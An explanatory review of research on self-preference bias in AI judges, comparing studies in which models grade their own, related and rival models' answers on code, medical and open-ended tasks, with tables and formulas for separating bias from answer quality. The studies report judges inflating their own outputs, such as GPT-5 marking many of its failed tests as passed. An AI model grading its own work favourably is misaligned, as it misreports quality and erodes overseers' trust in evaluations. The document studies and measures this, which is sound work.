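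In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether rubrics leave less room for favouritism, since the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets one specific criterion. They used criteria that a program can verify. Some came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. For the others, they took 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and turned each of the 5,685 software tests into a yes/no criterion. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models, wrote answers and then judged their own and one another's.

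The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models. A lenient judge makes many of these errors on every model's answers, so leniency alone gives a ratio of 1. The table shows the results for eight of the judges on the programming problems.

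| Judge | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

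GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed. These errors had little effect on its accuracy because its programs failed so few tests. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to overlook a failure by the related model GPT-oss-120B as one by an unrelated model.

Problem difficulty explains some of GPT-5's result, but not most of it. GPT-5 fails mostly on hard problems, where its mistakes may be subtle enough to mislead any judge, whoever wrote the program. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to 14 or 15 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next, and zero in the easiest, where GPT-5 overlooked none of its own failures. When they compared GPT-5 with one strong rival at a time, using only tests that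 both had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12. Difficulty may explain more of GPT-oss-120B's result, since its ratio was only 1.1 in the hardest group.

The bias was much smaller on IFEval. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close enough to 1 that chance could explain them. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, based on only seven errors. The bias may be smaller because it is easy to see whether an answer contains a comma, whereas predicting what a program will do requires the same reasoning as writing it. A judge that misunderstood the problem when writing the program may well misunderstand it again. This explanation fits the finding about shared mistakes, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

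On IFEval, the open models showed considerably stronger self-preference when they picked the better of two answers than when they checked answers against criteria. The researchers suggest that seeing both answers together makes it easier for a judge to recognise its own.

Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people, to see how much the bias could change a benchmark score. No program can check these criteria, so they used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more out of 100 than the reference did, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. The researchers see a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves, but five of the twelve judges scored themselves lower than the reference did, and the two Llama models were less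 likely to overlook their own failures than those of other models.

### Every family judging every pair

The reference on HealthBench was itself a panel of AI judges from the same families as the models they scored. Awuni and colleagues measured family preference without a reference, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, every family's judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

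An answer that won in both orders counted as 1, one that lost in both counted as 0, and a contradiction counted as a half. Let P(j, c) be the average support that family j's judge gave to answers from family c. Each comparison shares out one point between two families, so a judge's support always averages 0.5 across the four families, however it votes. The support can therefore be written as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c).

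Here b(c) is how much better or worse than average family c does with the whole panel, which reflects the quality of its answers. The last term, g(j, c), is the additional support family c gets from judge j in particular. The b values sum to zero across the four candidate families. The g values sum to zero across the candidates for each judge and across the judges for each candidate.

The obvious test of whether family f's judge is biased is to compare its support for f with its support for the other three families. Because the b values add up to zero, the other three must average −b(f)/3, and the same holds for g. Subtracting their average support from the judge's support for f gives

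4/3 × (b(f) + g(f, f)).

This measure mixes bias with quality. Even a completely fair judge from a strong family gets a high result, because its family writes better answers, while a biased judge from a weak family can still look fair.

The alternative is to keep the candidate family the same and change the judge. The support that f gets from its own judge, minus the average support it gets from the other three judges, is

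4/3 × g(f, f).

The quality term b(f) is the same for all four judges, so it cancels. The table gives both results as percentages of the available support.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Obvious comparison | Same family, different judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
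| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Compared with the other judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each raised their own family's support by 7.6 points. The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look impartial. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% support and the other families 46.0% on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. But the other judges also rated Qwen highly and Yi poorly. Across all four families, this gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

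The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. If judges had no family preference, an average this large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 experiments. The lift is somewhat larger than a single judge's favouritism because the other three judges are not neutral. For example, when the Llama judge compares Yi with Llama, its preference for Llama lowers Yi's support. If every judge gave its own family a fixed bonus, the lift would be four thirds of that bonus, so an average bonus of about five points would produce a lift of 6.7.

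The same correction changes the results on HealthBench. In Pombal and colleagues' published scores, GPT-5 rates itself about nine points higher than the other eleven judges do on average, twice the bonus measured against the reference. But several of those judges are small models that seem to underrate strong answers. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, GPT-5's advantage from judging itself was under three points. Llama 4 Maverick still rates itself lower than the other judges do, by almost three points on average.

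### The human check and the role of familiar text

Awuni and colleagues also checked whether same-family answers were better. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written each answer, agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. The researchers could match 248 of these to the judges' verdicts. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of how the odds of winning depend on several factors at once. Sharing a family with the judge had a coefficient of 0.370, equivalent to about 45% higher odds of winning. If the judges had been rewarding better answers, adding the human verdict to the model should have reduced this coefficient, but it rose slightly, to 0.382.

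This result is reassuring but less informative than it seems. All four judges assessed every answer, so each answer received one judgement from its own family's judge and three from the others. This design had already balanced answer quality between own-family and other-family judgements, so adjusting for the human verdict could change little. The design is therefore the strongest evidence against a quality explanation.

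The researchers then examined how familiar each answer was to the judge. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and text it could easily have written gets high probabilities. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other answers. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

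When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, the family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Much of the apparent preference for a judge's own family may therefore be a preference for predictable text. The researchers do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Coefficients in a logistic regression can change for technical reasons when a factor is added, and some third property could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. They also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. The remaining family effect was small but statistically significant.

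A lift of 6.7 points is large compared with the differences between models on leaderboards. Among the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0 in May 2026, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours were smaller than that, and the median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because AlpacaEval uses different models and a different kind of win rate. In their own data, Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with a candidate reached a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes were unrelated to favouritism, because removing any one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2% and 13% of results.

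### How far the four-family result goes

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues analysed the data in 72 different ways, varying the judges' size, the source of the prompts and the treatment of ties. The average lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge cut the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The main experiment used compressed versions of the judges, so the researchers repeated part of it with smaller judges at full precision. The average was similar, at 6.6 points, but the separate results for Qwen and Llama were no longer statistically significant.

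Position effects also make the size of the bias harder to determine. A judge that has a weak preference and otherwise chooses at random will contradict itself on at most half of all pairs when the order changes. The Gemma judge did so on 79% of pairs, which means it was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. Each contradiction counts as a tie, so any family preference on that pair disappears from the result. The lift was 21.1 points on pairs where judges gave the same verdict in both orders, but these are probably the pairs with the clearest differences, and more of them come from steadier judges such as Qwen, so this figure isn't a better estimate of the true bias.

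The human labels were also noisy. The two annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, and the panel matched their consensus only 57% of the time. The most important limit, however, is that all four families are open models from 2024, while developers now mostly use newer commercial models as judges.

### Newer commercial judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to current models. They took 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked a medical search service. Eight models answered each question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without names. They measured self-preference as the average rank an answer got from the other seven models minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it, so a positive figure means the model placed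 its own answer higher than the others did on average.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Share of rivals it ranked below itself | Places gained from its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
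| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. When the researchers extended the comparison to both models in each family, the average was 1.27. They couldn't tell how much of this was family preference, because the calculation also included the judge's own answer.

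The third column shows again that a judge's ranking of its own answers is not enough to establish self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, and the other judges largely agreed. The Qwen judges usually ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges ranked them. The measure is also limited for judges whose answers already rank near the top. The other judges ranked Opus 5's answers about second on average, so Opus 5 could not have ranked them much more than one place higher.

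One biased vote in eight can change a close ranking. Based on the published averages, leaving out each model's verdict on itself would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. The effect would be far larger if GPT-5.6 Sol were the only judge.

Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias when the judges had no list of criteria (1.26 places), and the bias was positive in all 30 medical specialties. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was roughly half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not yet have a human verdict to check the judges against. It shows that each judge is more generous to itself than the other judges are, but not which judge is right about a particular answer.

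Direct comparisons between two commercial models can produce more extreme results. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 500 cases from the records of a Chinese AI assistant. GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same comparison, it preferred GPT-5.1's answers only 13.2% of the time. The researchers had also trained a separate scoring model on users' likes and dislikes, which rated 57% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers as good, compared with 37% of GPT-5.1's. This suggests that GPT-5.2's judgments were further from what users wanted than Gemini's, although Gemini's may still have overstated its own lead.

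*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, found a much milder effect. It analysed 7,489 decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses were unacceptable. Judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

### Judges that do not fit the pattern

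Some judges seem neutral or even harsher towards models of their own kind. The most striking case in *UXBench* is Claude Opus 4.7, which chose its own answers only 41% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 24% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hong and colleagues conclude that it underrates its family. Other judges' results for the same pairs make this less clear. GPT-5.2 chose Claude's answers only 17% of the time against GPT-5.1, and Gemini chose them 15% of the time against Gemini, so both rated Claude lower than it rated itself. But each of these judges was related to Claude's opponent. Without a neutral judge for the same pairs, the results could mean that Claude underrates its own answers, or only that it is less biased than its rivals.

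*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a cleaner exception because it compares how different judges score the same model family. Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families 3.8 and 2.6 points more than the other judges did, while the Qwen judge gave its family 2.8 points less. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, however, the Qwen judge clearly favoured its own family. A judge's bias on one task therefore does not reliably predict its bias on another, even within the same model line.

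A judge can also favour its own family without changing the ranking. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judge AI agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. It reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family, but on one of its two measures, each judge scored the agent built on its own family five or six points higher than the other judge did. Both judges still ranked the four agents in the same order, though the GPT-5.4 agent trailed the Claude agent by ten points under the Gemini judge and by four under the GPT judge.

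## The view that most measured self-preference is error or deserved credit

A model can vote for its own answers often without favouring them. If it usually writes the better answer, a fair judge would usually choose that answer too. If it got a problem wrong because it didn't understand the problem, it will probably struggle to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Researchers who hold this view accept that judges vote for their own wrong answers surprisingly often, but they doubt that authorship is a major cause.

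### Deserved and harmful votes on checkable tasks

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether a judge that preferred its own answer was right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

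Models that solved more problems also voted for themselves more, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. But they were more accurate judges on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90.

The researchers then calculated two shares from these one-right, one-wrong questions. The deserved share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself that went to a correct answer. The harmful share is the proportion of questions on which the judge voted for itself, among those it got wrong and its opponent got right. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a deserved share of 97% and a harmful share of 86%.

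A judge can deserve most of its votes for itself and still vote for most of its own wrong answers, because the first rate is a share of its votes for itself and the second is a share of its wrong answers. Suppose a judge answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and five incorrectly, then votes for itself on 90 of the 95 and four of the five. It deserved 96% of its 94 votes for itself, but it also voted for 80% of its wrong answers.

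A high deserved share is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a judge that voted for itself on all 100 questions without reading them would still score 95%. The harmful share is harder to dismiss. It was highest among the most capable models, and Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues suggest that these models are overconfident. But a judge overconfident about a wrong solution might favor the same solution from any other model, and this experiment could not test that.

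### Reference verdicts for open-ended answers

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key. For these, *Beyond the Surface*, by a separate group (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used the majority verdict of three unrelated models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference.

Their measure starts from the Bradley–Terry model. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let b be the bonus that the judge gives its own answer. The judge votes for itself with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), while an unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). The measured bias is the average of

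σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

If b is zero, the result is zero no matter how good the judge's answers are. In practice, the researchers take the win rate the judge gives itself and subtract its win rate under the reference.

Comparing judges with a reference can change which one looks biased. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The Llama judge gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But Qwen's reference win rate was 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points.

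Biases this small are about the size of the reference's own errors. On 100 prompts comparing two Llama models, the larger model's win rate was 66% according to the reference and 63% according to human annotators. The reference and the annotators agreed on 74% of individual verdicts. Because there were so few prompts, the human figure also has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Comparing a judge's votes with a reference verdict removes the credit its answers deserve, but it doesn't separate favouritism from incompetence. Incompetence may explain the larger biases. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, both against Llama-3.1-70B, and concluded that larger judges are less biased. But a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B may be unable to judge at all. If it chooses at random, it gives itself half the votes,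 and if the reference gives it 8% of the wins, the measured bias is 42 points even though it has no preference for its own answers.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) aimed to make that separation. They repeated four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen groups, and began by splitting the measured bias into two kinds of mistake.

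Let W be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better, according to an answer key or a reference verdict. Let m be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and u the average probability when it is worse. The judge's total support for itself is W·m + (1 − W)·u. Subtracting the support it deserves, W, gives

bias = (1 − W)·u − W·(1 − m).

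The first term is the unearned credit a judge gives itself when it votes for its own answer although that answer is worse. The second is the merit it fails to recognise when it votes against its own answer although that answer is better.

Suppose a judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 prompts and worse on 40. The judge votes for itself on 54 of the 60 and on 16 of the 40, so m is 0.9 and u is 0.4. It has given itself 70 votes when it deserved 60. The formula gives the same ten-point excess: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

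The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If the same judge had recognised only 44 of its 60 better answers, it would have given itself the 60 votes it deserved, and its measured bias would be zero despite 32 wrong verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on u, because harmful favouritism has to appear as votes for the judge's own worse answers.

### Replacing one wrong answer with another

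Their test, the evaluator quality baseline, keeps the judge, the prompt and the opponent's answer the same, but replaces the judge's losing answer with one from another model that also lost to that opponent. If several models lost, the test averages the judge's votes for them. This removes the judge's own answer from the comparison while keeping the question just as hard.

In the example above, the judge voted for 16 of its own 40 losing answers, or 40%. Suppose it also voted for 14 of the 40 replacements, or 35%. It would then have given most of the unearned credit regardless of who wrote the losing answer, and only the five-point excess could be due to authorship. The researchers use a paired t-test to check whether the average excess is larger than chance would explain.

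The table shows some of their results. The third column is the difference between the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for own losing answers (%) | Votes for other models' losing answers (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, general requests | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general requests | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
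| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

Without the baseline, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B look about equally biased on general requests. With it, Gemma's excess is more than four times Qwen's.

Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still had a statistically significant excess. The paper's abstract describes this as 51% "of examples", but it is a share of tests, not of individual answers. If no judge favoured its own answers, only about three of the 54 results would have been significant by chance, so the remaining effect is real for at least some judges.

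The other headline figure, 89.6%, is how much subtracting the baseline reduced judges' support for their own losing answers on average, which leaves 10.4%. That figure matches the average over the 50 tests that don't involve news summaries. The abstract could be read as saying that the significant cases contain 89.6% of the bias, but the results show the reverse.

The average remaining effect, a tenth of the original, understates the bias of some judges, because a judge with a negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets judges that clearly favour themselves. In the 28 significant tests, about a quarter of the original effect remained, or roughly ten points. This figure overstates the typical judge's bias, because it includes only the tests with a clear excess.

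### Larger judges keep more of the effect

The baseline also reverses the finding that larger judges are less biased. All the judges below compared answers to general requests with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the opponent Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also used.

| Judge | Votes for own losing answers (%) | Votes for other models' losing answers (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
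| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model splits its votes evenly between the better and worse answers, whoever wrote the worse one, as a judge choosing at random would. Larger models reject more bad answers, but they improve faster at rejecting other models' bad answers than at rejecting their own. The 32-billion-parameter judge makes far fewer mistakes than the smallest one, but a larger share of its mistakes favour its own answers.

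Part of this trend may come from a difference in quality that the baseline misses. When a strong model loses to Llama-3.1-70B, its answer may be only slightly worse, while a weaker model's losing answer may be terrible. A fair judge would then vote for its own answer more often. News summaries may have the opposite problem. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better.

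The researchers tested this by using only the two replacement models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. On the three checkable benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B's average excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, so chance could explain the remainder. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9. Roytburg and colleagues describe the versions of their test as consistent. That is fair for the overall pattern, but the size of the effect in the strongest judges depends considerably on which replacement models are used.

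They also argue more directly that uncertainty explains the votes. They measured the entropy of each judge's verdicts, which is highest when the judge is split 50–50 and zero when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers were about as uncertain about the replacements, with a correlation of 0.85. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because a 20% chance of voting for an answer has the same entropy as an 80% chance, so a judge could switch from rejecting an answer to backing it without changing the entropy.

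### Experiments that found no favouritism

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest null result. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then decided whether each review had caught each error. Eight of the reviewing systems each used models from only one of these companies, so the researchers could compare that company's judge with the other two.

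On astrophysics papers, judges credited their own company's reviewers with 1.37 percentage points fewer catches than the other judges did (95% interval −2.41 to −0.39). On machine-learning papers, they credited them with 0.17 points fewer (−0.97 to +0.66). Adjusting for each judge's general leniency hardly changed these figures. When only one judge credited a catch, that judge should come from the reviewer's own company about a third of the time without favouritism, and favouritism would raise that share. The actual shares were 17% for astrophysics and 24% for machine learning.

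These judges had little room for bias because they had a description of each planted error and only had to look for it in the review. They were unanimous 93.5% of the time. A separate panel had the harder job of deciding whether other general criticisms in the reviews were valid, and its members agreed much less. Zubeldia and colleagues did not run the family comparison for that panel.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, asked whether models resist corrections to their own writing. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke an instruction, such as using only capital letters. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit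 in a new conversation.

Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval of −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that authors defended their drafts. When authors rejected an edit, they named a flaw in it in 38 of 39 cases. One objected that adding a required name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme, which the program could not detect.

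This result is less secure because the comparison models differed widely in how often they rejected edits. Author models from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of edits, while the comparison models rejected between 9% and 44%. A comparison model that rejects many edits can hide an author model's tendency to reject them. Guey and Bougault say the experiment could miss effects smaller than about 13 points, and they describe self-preference in this setting as "weak or absent" rather than disproved.

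*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no evidence of self-preference on an open-ended task. GPT-OSS-120B scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the average from three other judges, and usually below it, but it was the only model in the study that judged itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test and also found no self-preference when models judged unlabelled selections of story ideas, once the analysis allowed for quality and strictness.

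### How both sets of results can hold

These findings can be consistent with the family lift of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues measured. Their experiment compares different judges on the same answer, while the evaluator quality baseline compares different answers under the same judge. The first comparison can show a large effect even when the second shows none.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A is right only on the first 50 while B is right only on the other 50. As a judge, each model votes for whichever answer matches its own. Judge A therefore always votes for A and judge B always votes for B, so changing the judge reverses every verdict. If A's 50 wrong answers were replaced with another model's answers containing the same mistakes, judge A would vote for those too, so its excess is zero. Someone choosing between A and B has good reason to call both judges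 biased, even though neither judge's votes depend on who wrote an answer.

Goel and colleagues found that shared mistakes of this kind are common. They count as favouritism in a comparison between judges but mostly as error under the baseline. They are unlikely to explain all of the measured self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, Qwen2.5-32B still had an average excess of 11.8 points on the checkable benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-72B had 7.9. These judges seem to prefer something about their own explanation of a wrong answer as well as the answer itself.

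Differences in judging skill could also produce part of the family lift. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7% support, while the other judges gave Yi 42.1%. A judge that chose at random would give every family 50%, so a random Yi judge would show a lift of 7.9 points, slightly more than the 7.6 that Awuni and colleagues measured. The Yi judge may have had real preferences that happened to average out, but its lift alone is not good evidence of favouritism. The Gemma judge gave its own family 54.3%, a lift of 8.4 points, and random choice would produce about half of that lift.

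"Only 10.4% remains" and "6.7 points" also measure different quantities, so they are not competing estimates. The family lift is a change in support across all of a family's answers, whereas Roytburg and colleagues' excess applies only to answers that lost. A ten-point excess adds five points to the overall score of a judge that loses half its comparisons, but only one point if the judge loses a tenth.

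The type of task matters too. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same review to different judges, much as Awuni and colleagues did with answers, and found no favouritism. The judges in Zubeldia's study looked for a known error, while those in the four-family experiment had to decide which of two open-ended answers was better.

Both lines of research still find some self-preference. Awuni and colleagues found a small family preference after controlling for quality and for how predictable the text was to the judge, and Roytburg and colleagues found the largest excess self-preference mainly in their more capable judges. Those judges were mostly open models from 2024, so the remaining effect may differ in newer ones.

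## What a judge responds to: familiar text, recognised authorship or a label

Two judges can favour their own answers equally strongly for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Deleting model names from a test helps only if the judge was reacting to names, and rewriting the answers helps only if it was reacting to their wording. Researchers have proposed four main causes besides shared mistakes, which a judge would excuse in any model's answer. The table lists these four with tests that could separate them.

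| Suspected cause | What raises the score | Test that could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | The judge detects that it wrote the answer | Change how well the judge recognises its text, without changing the text |
| Familiarity | The judge finds the wording predictable, whoever wrote it | Compare equally predictable answers by different authors |
| Label | The prompt states who wrote the answer | Change the stated author and nothing else |
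| Conversation position | The answer appears as the judge's own earlier message | Move the same answer to a different message |

Self-recognition and familiarity are the hardest to tell apart, because a model's own text is usually more predictable to it and may also be recognisable. Rewording an answer to hide its author can change both how predictable and how recognisable it is, so a later drop in self-preference doesn't show which change caused it.

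### Training judges to recognise their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. The researchers showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model. They asked the model, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

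The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the authorship question, using 500 articles, and both became more than 90% accurate. The fine-tuned models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more, and the relationship was close to linear.

This is better evidence of cause than a correlation among ordinary models, because the researchers changed recognition deliberately and preference changed with it. They also checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries. It apparently had not, since judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference score of 0.46 against the originals, where 0.5 is neutral.

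However, training a model on one question may change how it answers a similar one. Both questions used the same layout and required the answer "1" or "2". After hundreds of examples in which its own summary was the right choice, a model might keep choosing it when asked about quality instead.

The control experiments by Panickssery and colleagues don't settle whether self-recognition causes self-preference. The researchers trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and these copies showed the same linear relationship between the two. The researchers see this as evidence that the relationship isn't a side effect of training on authorship, but it could also mean that a third property affects both scores. They describe their evidence for a causal link as initial, and they had no human ratings of the summaries, so the models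 may have favoured their own summaries partly because those were better.

### Training judges to claim another model's text

A stricter test is to train a judge to identify another model's text as its own. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained GPT-OSS 20B to do this with Qwen 3.0 30B's answers, then had it rank answers from several models to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval. Qwen's answers moved up by 1.14 places on average. When they trained Qwen to identify the larger GPT-OSS 120B's answers as its own, those answers moved up by 0.33 places. Training the judges to recognise their own text also raised their own answers, by up to 0.76 places for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.45 for Qwen.

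This result is hard to explain by familiarity alone. The training taught GPT-OSS to answer the authorship question, not to write like Qwen, so it probably did little to make Qwen's text more predictable to the model, although nobody measured this.

Training on one question may still have carried over to another. The effect was largest when the training resembled the judging task, with two answers shown together, and it was weaker and less consistent for other formats and subjects. Llama 3.1 8B even rated its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. The experiment suggests that recognition can cause self-preference in a specially trained judge, but it doesn't show that this happens in the judges people normally use.

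In ordinary judges, preference may lead to recognition rather than the reverse. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim authorship of text they consider good. When models compared two answers, their authorship choices closely followed their quality choices, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the task (1 would be a perfect fit). Models recognised their own answer well when the other came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. Quality judgements don't fully explain recognition, though, because estimated accuracy against an equally strong rival was still above 50% for 21 of 23 judge configurations.

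Correlations between recognition and preference are hard to interpret. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 across about 6,700 cases of harmful self-preference, but this could arise because judges claimed to have written the answers they already liked.

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program they were judging. Judges were 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failed test in a program they correctly claimed as in an unrelated model's program. When they did not claim a program they had written, the ratio was 0.72, so they were stricter than with unrelated models' programs. But a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one is more likely both to pass it and to claim it, so this pattern could appear even if recognition had no effect on the verdict.

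### Predictable text

The familiarity explanation doesn't require a judge to know who wrote anything. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

Suppose a model reads a three-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Replacing the last token with one of probability 1/64 doubles the perplexity to 8. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, controlling for this kind of predictability cut the family coefficient by 61%.

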